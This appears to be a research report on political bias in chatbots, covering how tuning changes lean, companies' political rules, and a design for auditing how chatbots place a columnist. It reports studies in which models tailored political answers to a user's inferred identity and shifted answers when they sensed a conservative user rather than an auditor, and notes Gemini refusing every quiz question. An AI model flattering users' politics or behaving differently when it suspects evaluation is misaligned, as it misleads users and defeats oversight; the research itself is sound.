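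In *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) gave twelve political and social scales to Llama 3.1 8B before and after tuning. The tuned version's answers were further left by an average of 11% of a scale's length, but they were further left on only seven scales, further right on four and unchanged on one. The largest shift, 95%, was on a scale measuring sexism. Without that scale, the average shift would be about 3%.

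The base model strongly agreed with every statement on the sexism scale and with a statement that the country needs "a mighty leader". This may reflect a habit of agreeing more than a conservative lean. Base models often answer questionnaires oddly. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), the base version of an OLMo model answered "no" all 1,222 times. A base Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave "yes" an average probability of 55%, which varied by only about 9 percentage points between questions. After tuning, the average was 50%, but the variation was 41 points. Tuning had turned answers that were close to even odds into definite ones. Some of the lean that appears after tuning may therefore be hard to detect beforehand because the base model has no steady answer to measure.

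Neuman and colleagues also asked seven chatbots to estimate how they would have answered without fine-tuning. The chatbots mostly said they would have been less liberal. This is weak evidence, because a model has no record of its own training, as the researchers acknowledge.

Ceron and colleagues tested OLMo 3 before tuning, after training on example answers, and after direct preference optimization (DPO). Its stances on eight policy issues kept the same direction at all three stages but changed in strength. The example answers contained 6.28 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, and the preference data contained 4.46, compared with 1.66 to 2.55 in the text-prediction datasets of the models in the study. Tuning therefore seems to have strengthened a lean that was already there, but the evidence is only correlational and comes from one model family.

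Tam's study is closer to the question of labels because it looks at how tuning changes descriptions. It tested Llama 3.1 8B on 84 unfinished sentences before and after tuning. The base model often continued in a partisan voice. After "The Heritage Foundation promotes", it recited the conservative think tank's principles as if the foundation were speaking. After "The ACLU fights for", it wrote about the civil liberties group's work as "we". The voice wasn't always left-wing. The base model also wrote that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people".

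The tuned version wrote as an outside observer, beginning one answer with "The Heritage Foundation is a conservative think tank" and then listing the foundation's positions. So tuning doesn't always make a model less likely to use a political label. In the opening that Tam quotes, though, the tuned model introduced the ACLU without calling it liberal. Two prompts can't establish a pattern, and the ACLU describes itself as nonpartisan. But a model that gives both sides on abortion could still label organisations on one side more often than those on the other.

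Tam also scored the hidden states with the partisan probe from the earlier Bernie Sanders experiment. The scores for the 84 prompts covered a range of 1.75 in the base model and only 0.40 in the tuned one. Tam then pushed the hidden states along features linked to particular kinds of partisan rhetoric. The base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke" after one push and "a moral imperative" after another. The tuned model described them neutrally both times.

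Tam concludes that tuning left the model's partisan knowledge in place but disconnected it from what the model writes. The disconnection can't be complete, because pushing the tuned model along the whole partisan direction did change its description of Sanders. The finding comes from one small 2024 model, and the probe was fitted to the tuned version, which makes the base model's scores harder to interpret. If larger chatbots work similarly, one that calls the columnist "hard to classify" may contain as much information about the columnist's politics as one that answers "right-leaning".

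### Is a left lean unavoidable?

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that any model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left. Hagendorff reasons that developers define harmlessness mainly as avoiding harm and treating people fairly, the values liberals weight most. Conservatives also value loyalty, authority and sanctity, which the developers' guidelines leave out. Honesty adds to the lean, in Hagendorff's view, because a truthful model follows scientific evidence that the far right rejects more often, on subjects such as climate change and vaccines. Hagendorff concludes that researchers who treat the left lean as a defect are in effect arguing against alignment.

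Some evidence fits the first part. When Neuman and colleagues asked seven chatbots to rank five moral values, all seven put care first and fairness second. But the researchers suggest several possible causes besides safety training, including the training texts, the people who rate answers, and the dominance of liberal ideas in academic ethics.

Hagendorff also says that political bias seems to enter during tuning. But OLMo 3's base model already took mostly left-leaning stances, so training for harmlessness can't be the only source of that model's lean.

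"Harmless" and "honest" don't settle most political disputes. An opponent of abortion thinks abortion harms somebody, and a supporter of strict sentencing wants to protect people from crime. A model that follows expert opinion also won't always take left-wing positions. For example, most economists oppose rent control and would side with the columnist against broad tariffs.

Developers can also tune a model to the right. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes tests from autumn 2025 in which Gab's Arya landed in the furthest-right category of a Pew Research Center quiz and was the most conservative of the seven chatbots on both axes of the Political Compass. Hagendorff could reply that Arya isn't aligned in the relevant sense, and it was unreliable. It answered 42.5% of the questions differently when the researchers repeated them, and in the later *Washington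 Post* test, half the time it gave only left-leaning arguments. Arya shows that a developer can choose a different lean, but not that a right-leaning model can be equally harmless and honest.

Tam questions whether the tests measure a lean at all. A questionnaire that allows only "agree" or "disagree" rules out a balanced answer, so the model has to choose a side it might not take in ordinary use. This can't explain the whole lean, since some tests with free-form answers found one too. But it suggests that a tuned model's lean depends partly on whether the question allows it to hedge.

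Hagendorff's argument works best as an explanation of why models lean left on subjects such as discrimination and climate change. It doesn't show that they must lean left in general.

### Does safety training cause over-use of the centre label?

Kennedy and colleagues suggested that cautious safety training might make models call too many articles centrist. The best evidence for this comes from *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), in which Osman, Kutlu and colleagues collected 4,600 posts by about 200 politicians in 23 countries. They asked each model whether it supported each post, opposed it, was neutral or wasn't sure. In all three pairs of models they compared, the tuned version gave neutral answers more often.

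| Model | Neutral answers before tuning | Neutral answers after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.1% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 11.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 5.1% | 16.2% |

Tuning also changed how the models' answers varied. The researchers asked about each post in five wordings. Gemma's answers agreed 60.8% of the time before tuning and 49.5% after. With the neutral and "not sure" answers removed, agreement was almost the same before and after tuning, at 67.8% and 68.2%. So the tuned model's answers mostly shifted between taking a side and staying neutral, and they shifted between support and opposition no more than before. If placements work the same way, a tuned chatbot might call the columnist right-leaning in one conversation and centrist in the next, but rarely left-wing.

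However, these answers describe the model's own stance, and a model that refuses to take sides on tariffs can still recognise that an author is protectionist. The comparison also covers all the tuning between the base model and the finished assistant, so it can't show that safety training caused the increase. Learning to follow instructions might be enough to cause it, because a base model may ignore the "neutral" option.

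The evidence from actual labels is mixed. Llama 3.1's answers became more neutral in Osman's test, but in Kennedy's test it mostly placed articles too far right. Unless the two tests used very different versions of the model, a model that gives more neutral answers doesn't reliably overuse the centre label.

OLMo 3 would allow a better test. Researchers could give its base model and each tuned version the same opinion columns, with a few worked examples to show the base model the task. Human readers would have to label each column separately. The models would need different options for "centrist", "mixed views" and "not political", because a cautious model might otherwise use "centrist" for all three. The researchers could then repeat the tuning without the safety examples. If the model over-used the centre label only when its training included those examples, safety training would be the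 likely cause. If the base model already over-used the label, something other than safety training would have to be the cause.

Collecting numerical scores alongside the labels would help show whether tuning had changed how far the model spreads authors along the scale, the cut points between labels, or how often it gives a label at all.

### What the companies tell their chatbots to do

Anthropic's published system prompt for Claude Opus 5, dated 9 November 2026, contains unusually specific rules for describing politicians, candidates and parties. Under these rules, Claude should treat every side with the same willingness, effort and tone, and its answers should differ only where the facts differ. When a user asks where a politician stands, Claude should describe the politician's positions and record without volunteering arguments for or against them. When a user asks for a judgment, Claude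 should answer fully and then briefly give the strongest arguments on the other side.

The prompt also tells Claude to state settled facts plainly but to add no verdict of its own on what is "genuinely contested". It is a settled fact that Bernie Sanders is on the left, but the columnist's place on the spectrum is open to dispute, so Claude might label Sanders directly but only describe the columnist's views on trade, guns and abortion. The rules don't mention columnists, so it is uncertain how far Claude applies them to writers.

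Based on Claude's output about its own instructions, the programmer Simon Willison reports that the unpublished parts include sections on memory, past chats and web search.

OpenAI's main public document, the Model Spec, describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* says a model should follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. The company gives respect for human autonomy as one reason, and says it doesn't want to be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists rules from the 2025 version, including "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". Both are user-level rules, meaning defaults that a user can change.

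Claude and ChatGPT could answer the same request differently. If a reader asks for a one-word label, Claude's instructions allow it to decline and explain why. Under OpenAI's rules, a user's request for a short answer should carry more weight, so ChatGPT may be more likely to say "centrist" or "right-leaning". Developers who build on an OpenAI model can also adjust how it presents content, but according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, they may not present a chatbot as neutral while secretly promoting an agenda.

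Models don't always follow their written rules. OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec* reported that the company's models followed the Spec better than before but still had considerable room to improve. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* describes OpenAI's 2025 research on political bias, which checks whether ChatGPT expresses personal opinions, amplifies a user's emotional language or covers a subject one-sidedly. These checks don't directly test placements, so a chatbot could pass them all and still put the columnist in the wrong place.

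The available evidence on Google and xAI comes from tests and public remarks instead of written rules. In the Brookings tests, Gemini refused every question on both political quizzes, even after repeated requests. Claude's behaviour changed between versions. Sonnet 4 usually answered and added context, while Sonnet 4.5 often refused, so a new release can change how readily a chatbot takes a political position. The questions were about the chatbots' own views, and Gemini and Claude might have been more willing to describe somebody else's.

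xAI's changes to Grok have been more direct. In July 2025, Grok told a user that the biggest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation and disinformation. Elon Musk, who runs the company, called the answer "idiotic" and promised to fix it in the morning. The version released the next day gave low birth rates as the answer. Brookings also cites a *New York Times* test in which more than half of Grok's answers to a set of political questions moved to the right between May and July. Such a change could affect how Grok describes the columnist, but neither test asked it to place anyone.

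### A character for the assistant

The base model in Tam's study could write as the Heritage Foundation or as the ACLU. Some researchers think of tuning as choosing one character from the many that a base model can imitate and making it the default. On this view, a model trained on certain answers learns what sort of character would give them and picks up that character's other traits too.

The results from Graham and colleagues fit this view. Right-leaning answers about economics also moved GPT-4.1 to the right on other subjects, and so did a preference for country music. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) examines the same kind of spillover in Llama and Qwen models and tests a way to limit it. An assistant's character may also include traits that nobody meant to teach. OLMo 3 agreed with the user more than twice as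 often after DPO, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*.

If two companies choose different characters, their chatbots can label the columnist differently even if they learned the same facts. Suppose one company's assistant resembles a careful encyclopedia editor and another's resembles an outspoken political commentator. Both have learned about the columns on guns and abortion, but the two characters call for different kinds of answers. The first assistant might write that the columnist "combines libertarian and liberal positions", while the second might simply say "right-leaning".

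The two chatbots should then differ in the same way about many writers. The editor would also avoid labelling a left-wing writer with unusual views on immigration. If the chatbots disagree only about this columnist, the cause is more likely to be a difference in what they have read.

But character can't explain everything. Brookings found that Grok had moved right on the Political Compass but still scored as an "establishment liberal" on the Pew quiz, which doesn't look like one consistent personality. In the cross-topic study, the default version of Llama 3.2 3B scored on opposite sides of zero for crime and gender.

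*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* supports the same conclusion. It gave five models left-wing, centrist or right-wing personas through the system prompt. The persona accounted for 24.9% of the variation in DeepSeek V3.1's political scores and 11% to 21% in the other four models'. Differences between individual questions accounted for much more. A persona chosen through training might have a stronger effect than one assigned in a prompt, but the subject of a column would probably still matter.

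### The person asking

A chatbot can also adapt its answer to the user, especially if its training rewarded agreement. The same study tested this by giving 13 models short news items with evidence for both sides of a policy dispute and asking for their opinions. The prompts included a political identity for the user, such as "Committed Conservatives", an opinion, both, or neither.

All 13 models moved towards the views they associated with the user's identity, even when the user had expressed no opinion. On the scale from −10 to +10, Kimi K2.5's average shifts for right-wing and left-wing identities differed by 15.8 points, while Llama 3.3 70B's differed by only 4.6. When users stated opinions, Llama moved towards them, with a gap of 10.3 points, while Kimi moved away, with a gap of −5.2. Across the models, sensitivity to identity and sensitivity to stated opinions had a rank correlation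 of −0.76, so a model that doesn't move towards a user's opinions may still shift a lot in response to the user's identity.

When a user gave both an identity and an opinion, the average shift was close to the larger of the shifts that each produced alone, rather than their sum. When the two conflicted, the shift sometimes followed the identity. For example, Kimi still moved 6.9 points to the right when a "Committed Conservative" expressed a left-leaning opinion.

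The shifts are probably larger than in most everyday conversations about politics. The prompt asked for an analysis "for a user whose background is provided below", which invites the model to tailor its answer, and then described the user's political group. The researchers note, however, that long conversations could produce larger shifts than their single exchanges did. The scores are also imprecise. In a check of 100 answers, the average score from the three judge models correlated at only 0.63 with human ratings.

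A Princeton study, the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), tested a more realistic case by auditing ChatGPT through the accounts of 160 American users in five states with competitive Senate races, just before the November midterms. A browser extension that the participants installed asked ChatGPT each political question twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two models from different companies then rated the answers from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans), without knowing which answers had used memory.

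ChatGPT's answers vary even without memory, so the researchers measured the average difference between answers with and without it, then subtracted the usual difference between repeated answers. The remaining difference was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Memory moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. Both effects were statistically significant, but the results are preliminary.

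Some individual answers changed much more. One Democrat in Michigan, whose main concern was protecting democracy, asked how to vote in the Senate race. Turning memory on moved the answer's rating from 0 to −3, and ChatGPT recommended the Democratic candidate. Only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote made such a recommendation. The sources and tone were about the same with memory on or off, so most of the difference seems to have come from what the answers emphasised.

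Neither study had a chatbot place an author, but what a chatbot emphasizes could easily affect the label. If ChatGPT remembers that a user cares about gun laws, it may describe the columnist mainly by the columns on guns and conclude "right-leaning". A user who has often asked about abortion rights might get "centrist". This could happen even if the chatbot didn't guess either user's party.

The Princeton results suggest that memory of a user's party could change where ChatGPT places the columnist, but they do not show in which direction. For a Republican user, ChatGPT might present the columnist as a sensible centrist or as a fellow conservative, either of which would favour the user's side.

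An effect of that size would rarely change the label for authors with clear politics. Suppose ChatGPT's ratings of an author follow a bell curve, and memory shifts them 0.1 standard deviations to the right for one user and 0.1 to the left for another. If the author's average rating without memory is exactly at the cutoff for "right-leaning", the first user gets that label 54% of the time and the second 46%. If the average is two standard deviations below the cutoff, they get it about 3% and 2% of the time.

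Memory can also make a comparison between two chatbots misleading. Someone who has used ChatGPT for years and opens Claude for the first time is comparing an assistant that may have information about their politics with one that has none. Turning memory off reduces the difference, but the Princeton researchers note that models can often still have access to a user's full name and general location.

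## How to audit political placements

To check a chatbot's label for the columnist, an auditor needs an established position to compare it with, and few columnists have one. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* could compare models with parties because parties vote in parliament and political scientists survey experts about where each party stands. Columnists don't cast public votes, so the auditor has to choose a standard for comparison, preferably before asking any chatbot. Choosing afterwards makes it tempting to pick the standard that gives the expected result.

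### Four yardsticks for an author

The easiest check is to compare a chatbot's placement with how the author describes their own politics. Bari Weiss, the founder of *The Free Press*, has called herself a "left-leaning centrist". According to AllSides' *Bari Weiss*, four publications, including *Haaretz* and *Business Insider*, have described her as conservative. AllSides rates her Center. Three reviewers, one each from the left, centre and right, confirmed that rating in April 2025, but the company still reports low or initial confidence in it.

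The blogger Andrew Sullivan is a similar case. Romenesko, in *The 25 most influential liberals in U.S. media, according to Forbes*, quotes Forbes's complaint that Sullivan "clings unconvincingly to the 'conservative' label" after endorsing Barack Obama. AllSides rates him Lean Right in *Andrew Sullivan*, but readers who disagree with that rating place him at Center on average. A chatbot could find a human source for calling Sullivan liberal, centrist or conservative.

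Self-descriptions are still some evidence of a person's politics. *A Political Spectrograph* (2025) found that people's general description of their own ideology largely matched the average of their self-placements on separate issues. But both measures are self-assessments, so they could agree and both be wrong. Authors also have more reason than survey respondents to choose a label for its effect on readers.

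Expert panels are the usual standard for placing parties, but experts' own politics can bias their placements. *Experts' political preferences and their impact on ideological bias* (Curini, 2010) found evidence of ideological bias in almost 16% of the placements analysed, especially those of right-wing parties. *Anchoring the Experts* cites earlier work suggesting that experts who know less about a party may place it too close to the centre. That would be a serious problem when placing authors, because few political scientists have read much by a columnist with a modest following, so an auditor would have to give the experts the columns to read.

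Experts in different countries seem to mean much the same thing by left and right, at least on economics. In *A Global Scale of Economic Left–Right Party Positions*, De la Cerda, Bakker and colleagues (2026) compared placements from Europe, Latin America, Australia, Israel, Canada and the United States. The raw scores had a correlation of 0.992 with scores corrected for differences in how experts used the scale, although some parties' scores changed noticeably. Adding more experts may not help much if they disagree. Ecker, Jenny and colleagues (2021) found that disagreement among experts explained more of the difference between expert placements and other measures than the number of experts did.

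Ratings from a politically mixed panel of readers come closer to what the public means by "centrist". For AllSides' *Rating the Bias of CBS News, Newsweek, The Daily Wire, MS NOW* (2025), 438 people rated content from five news outlets without seeing the source. *The Hill* averaged −1.15 on a scale from −9 to +9, just past the cutoff of −1 for Lean Left. Respondents on the right rated it Lean Left, while those on the left and in the centre rated it Center. The *Daily Wire* averaged 3.5, which is Right, but respondents on the right rated it Lean Right.

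*The Hill* could have received a different label from a panel with a few more left-wing members. An auditor should fix the panel's composition in advance and report each group's average. AllSides says its ratings aren't "accurate" measurements, since it considers bias subjective.

Readers can also respond to something other than policy. *Trump and the Shifting Meaning of "Conservative"* (2022) used 9,030 pairwise comparisons of politicians by party activists to measure how conservative US senators seemed. YouGov reports that Jeff Flake and Ben Sasse had voted about as conservatively as Ted Cruz, but activists saw them as significantly more moderate, quite possibly because they opposed Donald Trump. A follow-up, *Has Donald Trump changed the perceived meaning of "conservative"?*, found that Trump influences which legislators and policies people see as conservative, but its evidence on whether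 the definition itself has changed was mixed. A panel of readers might therefore misjudge the free-market column against Trump's tariffs, just as a chatbot might.

The raters should score the columns before they talk to each other. Ad Fontes Media usually has three analysts rate each article, one each from the left, right and centre. They then see each other's scores and try to resolve their differences. That is sensible for a company that wants one rating per article, but an auditor also needs to know how far apart the initial scores were.

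Issue-by-issue coding is the nearest thing to a voting record. Noel's *Listening to the Coalition Merchants* used it to measure the ideology of American pundits from opinion pieces published between 1830 and 1990. Econlib (2011) describes a related paper in which researchers recorded each article's author, source and issue, and whether the author was for or against. They then used a statistical method called factor analysis to find which positions tended to go together.

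The result depends on what the author chooses to write about. Suppose the columnist publishes 20 columns supporting gun rights, five supporting free trade and five supporting abortion rights. Coders place the first two positions on the right and the third on the left, using a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right). If they count columns, the score is (25 − 5) / 30 = 0.67. If they count issues, it is (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33. Coding positions only as for or against also hides how strong they are.

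The views that go together also change over time. Among the pundits Noel studied, views on race had little to do with views on economics in the 1910s, but by 1950 the two were aligned. Coding also biases party placements towards the centre, and Ecker and colleagues found that this bias was substantial in positions derived from manifestos.

For most columnists, it is probably best to combine issue coding by people with a mixed panel that reads masked columns. The two methods have different weaknesses, since coders follow the positions and readers also react to tone. If the coders place the columnist at 0.5 on a scale from −10 to +10 and the panel chooses 1.5, the auditor should report a position between 0.5 and 1.5 and accept any placement in that range.

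### Why a language model can't supply the yardstick

Vlahos and colleagues reject using the strongest available model, or an average of several models, to score every author. This would be faster and cheaper than using a human panel, but they consider it circular because the models under test would help define the categories used to test them. They instead took their politicians' positions from expert ratings of parties. That option isn't available for most columnists.

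Suppose nine chatbots place the columnist between 2.3 and 2.7, and human readers and coders agree on 1. If the auditor measures accuracy against the chatbots' average, all nine chatbots look accurate and the people look wrong.

Averaging helps only to the extent that models make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine model judges had an average correlation (ρ) of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges (n) that would be equally informative, where k is the actual number of judges:

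n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the items (5.1%). If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. That test used labels such as "contradiction", not political ones, so the figure for political placements could be higher or lower. Using better models may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, as did models from the same developer.

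A standard based on models' own labels could also be politically skewed. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports that models frequently labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, and that they correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. If labels like these were the standard, a chatbot that correctly called an author far right would nearly always be marked wrong.

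*The Model as One Rater Among Several* reports that agreement among its models stayed the same as the panel grew from five to nine. It presents this as a sign that the scores are reproducible, without claiming that they are correct. The only human scores so far come from the researcher who also wrote the definitions the models follow, and the study says an independent human check is still needed.

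Models can still help, for example by picking out every column that mentions guns and quoting the sentences that take a position, so that people can check and score them.

### What existing audits measure

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall ran the largest audit with human judges. They put 30 political questions, on subjects such as school vouchers and the death penalty, to 24 models from eight companies. Americans who didn't know which model had written each answer compared the answers in pairs and judged their slant. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgments by 10,007 people, about 18 each.

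*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and xAI's had the second strongest. Google's and DeepSeek's were statistically indistinguishable from neutral on average. Asking a model to be neutral made its answers seem less biased. These models date from May 2025 or earlier, so the ranking may have changed.

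Hall acknowledges that users may see an incorrect answer as neutral or a correct one as slanted. The method measures perceived slant, so it is a good model for a reader panel, but the panel would have the same weakness.

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a test that compares how a model handles matching requests from opposite sides, such as one for a Democratic argument on healthcare and one for a Republican argument. The test used 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on whether both requests got equally good help (which Anthropic calls even-handedness), whether the answers acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model refused. On even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

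Claude was therefore grading itself as well as its competitors. As a check, Anthropic repeated some of the grading with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders agreed only 85% of the time in a similar test. The two models could still share mistakes, though. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

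OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions, which cover 100 topics in five versions each. The versions range from liberal and emotionally charged, through neutral, to conservative and emotionally charged. GPT-5 thinking graded the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more bias. The grading covered the faults described earlier, such as personal opinions and one-sided coverage, as well as dismissing the user's view and refusing without good reason.

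The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored up to 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias, but that total includes answers unrelated to politics.

These audits test a chatbot's own answers about policy, so a good score doesn't show that it places authors correctly. To test placements, an auditor has to ask the chatbot to place authors on a stated scale and compare its answers with a human benchmark.

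Matched pairs work well here too. Suppose the yardstick puts one author at −4 (left) and another at +4 (right). A chatbot that places them at −3 and +5 has shifted both to the right, while one that places them at −2 and +2 has pulled both towards the centre. If it labels the right-wing author but declines to label the left-wing one, it has treated them differently, even if the label is correct.

### Choosing authors and anchors

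A reasonable first audit might cover 60 authors, with 20 each from the United States, Britain and Spain. Each country's sample should include famous, moderately well-known and obscure authors, with a range from left to right at each level of fame. If all the obscure authors were moderates, the auditor couldn't tell whether a chatbot placed them near the centre because of their views or because it lacked information about them. The sample should also include authors with mixed views.

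The auditor then needs anchors to correct for how each chatbot uses the scale. These can be short descriptions of invented authors, such as "This columnist wants lower income taxes and fewer planning rules, supports public health insurance and favours current levels of immigration." Using invented authors gives every chatbot the same information, whereas two chatbots may have learned different things about a famous author. Differences in the ratings should then mostly reflect how the chatbots use the scale. De la Cerda and colleagues used descriptions of this kind, called anchoring vignettes, to compare experts. An audit might use eight, spread across the scale, with a few famous authors as a further check.

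### Four versions of the same question

Each chatbot should place each author in four ways:

| What the chatbot receives | What the placement mostly reflects |
|---|---|
| The name alone | The author's reputation |
| Masked text | The words, and any guess about who wrote them |
| Text with the true name | The words and the author's reputation |
| Text with a swapped name | The words and somebody else's reputation |

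The texts could be ten columns per author, drawn at random from the past year. Choosing the best-known columns would favour the subjects that made the author famous. All three text versions should use the same ten columns, so that only the name changes.

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) offers a good template for the swap, although it tested countries instead of authors. The researchers wrote descriptions of possible war crimes and other violations of international law, then exchanged the names of the aggressor and the target while keeping every other detail the same. They also included invented countries and pairs of countries with no recent conflict, to see how much the models' answers differed when politics was unlikely to matter.

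The researchers added another control that an audit of authors should copy. In some prompts, they kept the countries the same and reworded only the opening sentence. The rewording alone made the answers differ substantially, and swapping the countries added 1.24 points of difference on a 15-point scale. Without the reworded version, they might have attributed the whole difference to the country names.

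The auditor could put the same essay by the columnist under a left-wing writer's name, a right-wing writer's name and several invented names, since even an invented name can carry political associations. A sentence such as "when I worked at the *Wall Street Journal*" would reveal the swap, so the auditor should remove it from every version.

### Repeating the questions and recording the settings

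An auditor might word each question five ways and run each wording several times, always in a new conversation. Half the runs should list "left" first and half "right". The individual answers matter as well as their average. A chatbot that answers −6, +5, −4 and +5 averages zero, as does one that answers zero four times, but only the second has consistently called the author a centrist. *Navigating the digital spectrum* makes a similar point about the Political Compass, where a model that chooses answers at random ends up at the centre.

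As in the test proposed for OLMo 3, the auditor should give the chatbots separate options for "mixed views", "not political" and "I don't know enough about this author". The auditor should also count refusals separately, as Abboud and colleagues did, and decide in advance how to classify responses that neither explicitly refuse nor give a placement.

Auditing 60 authors takes 18,000 requests per chatbot, with ten columns per author, three text versions of each column, five prompt wordings and two runs of each combination. Asking about each name 100 times adds 6,000 requests. Sending this many is practical through the API but not by hand in an app.

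The app still needs its own test because readers use it. A smaller sample of 20 authors might be enough. The test should use new accounts with memory turned off, and run first with web search on and then with it off. Memory needs a separate test using accounts that have a history. Both chatbots should answer on the same day, since search results change.

For every answer, the auditor should record the exact model version, the date, the language, the system prompt if known, and the settings for search, memory and reasoning. In its own test, Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without, and warns that such differences may affect the results. OpenAI left web search out of its test, so its scores are weak evidence of how a chatbot behaves when it looks the columnist up.

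The audit should also vary who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* found that models changed their own political answers for a conservative user. When asked who had likely sent plain test questions, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of answers. Placements may shift less than the models' own views did, but an audit that uses only plain prompts could miss the placements a conservative reader would see.

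### When the chatbot recognises the author

Removing the byline doesn't hide a famous columnist's identity if the chatbot can recognize the writing. After each masked placement, the auditor should open a new conversation, show the same text and ask who wrote it. Asking in the original conversation before the placement would make the chatbot more likely to factor in the author's identity.

If a chatbot wrongly attributes the columnist's zoning essay to a well-known libertarian, that writer's reputation may also affect the label. The auditor should therefore separate the texts the chatbot attributed correctly, those it attributed to somebody else, and those it didn't attribute to anyone. Only the last group comes close to a test of the words alone, and even then the chatbot may have recognised something it didn't report.

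Comparing recognised with unrecognised texts can mislead, because chatbots mostly recognise famous authors, who may also write more openly partisan columns that are easier to label. A fairer comparison uses a single text that only one of two chatbots recognises, or several texts by the same author, of which the chatbot recognises only some.

The auditor could also pay little-known writers for unpublished columns and have a mixed panel place the columns. No chatbot could have seen these columns or anyone's comments on them. If two chatbots agree about the new columns but disagree about famous authors' published ones, the authors' reputations are a likely cause of the disagreement.

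### An example with invented numbers

Suppose two chatbots, with search and memory turned off, place the columnist on a scale from −10 to +10. Both call any score above 1.9 "right-leaning". All the numbers here are invented.

| Test | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name alone | 1.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Name alone, after scale correction | 1.3 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Unrecognised masked text, after scale correction | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

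The auditor uses the vignettes to correct for differences in scale use. Chatbot B rated all eight 0.3 points further right than A did, so the auditor subtracts 0.3 from B's scores. This removes a quarter of the original gap, which suggests that scale use is one cause. The correction can't prove why B's scale is shifted. The reason could be B's lean, its tuning or its understanding of the word "right". B might also use the scale differently for a real person than for a three-line description. B's corrected score is still above 1.9, so scale use alone doesn't explain the two labels.

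The gap then shrinks from 0.9 to 0.3 when the chatbots judge masked columns that neither recognises. This drop is half of the original gap, and it suggests that part of the disagreement comes from what each chatbot has learned about the columnist. It doesn't prove that their training texts differed. Tuning might make A more cautious about named people, or B might associate the name with a particular group. The ten columns might also be milder than the columnist's reputation, leaving less to disagree about.

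The auditor can test that last possibility by putting the true name back on the same columns. If the gap grows to 0.8, the name accounts for most of it. If it stays near 0.3, the name matters little once the chatbots have the columns to read. The auditor can also put the columnist's name on somebody else's columns. If this shifts B's placement to the right more than it shifts A's, B probably associates the name more strongly with the right.

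The remaining 0.3 could come from different readings of the columns, different guesses about the kind of person who wrote them, an imperfect scale correction or chance. If each chatbot's answers have a standard deviation of 0.8 and each chatbot answers 20 times per test, the 95% range for the 0.3 gap runs from about −0.2 to 0.8, so there may be no real difference. The range for the drop from 0.9 to 0.3 is wider, from about −0.1 to 1.3, because it combines the errors of four averages. With 100 answers per chatbot in each test, the range for the drop narrows to about 0.3 to 0.9.

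Even that is too optimistic if the 100 answers are about the same ten columns, because repeated answers about one column aren't independent. The auditor should calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole columns, and whole authors when averaging over the full sample. Abboud and colleagues did the equivalent with their scenarios.

The three gaps also can't show which chatbot is right. If the human yardstick puts the columnist between 0.5 and 1.5, A's placement from the name is acceptable and B's is too far right. If it puts the columnist between 2 and 3, B is right, and both chatbots placed the masked columns too far left. One columnist isn't enough to show how the chatbots behave in general, so the auditor would need to see the same pattern across many of the 60 authors.

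### What a chatbot should tell the user

Most people who ask about the columnist won't run an audit, but a chatbot could give them much of what they need in a short answer. It should name the yardstick, list the columnist's positions on the main issues, give a range and explain what the placement is based on.

A chatbot could say that the columnist falls between centrist and moderately right-leaning compared with the leaders of the two American parties. It could add that it based this assessment on ten columns published in 2026, in which the columnist supports free trade and gun rights, defends abortion rights and criticises both parties. A reader who cares mostly about guns could then reasonably call the columnist right-wing, and one who cares mostly about abortion could disagree.

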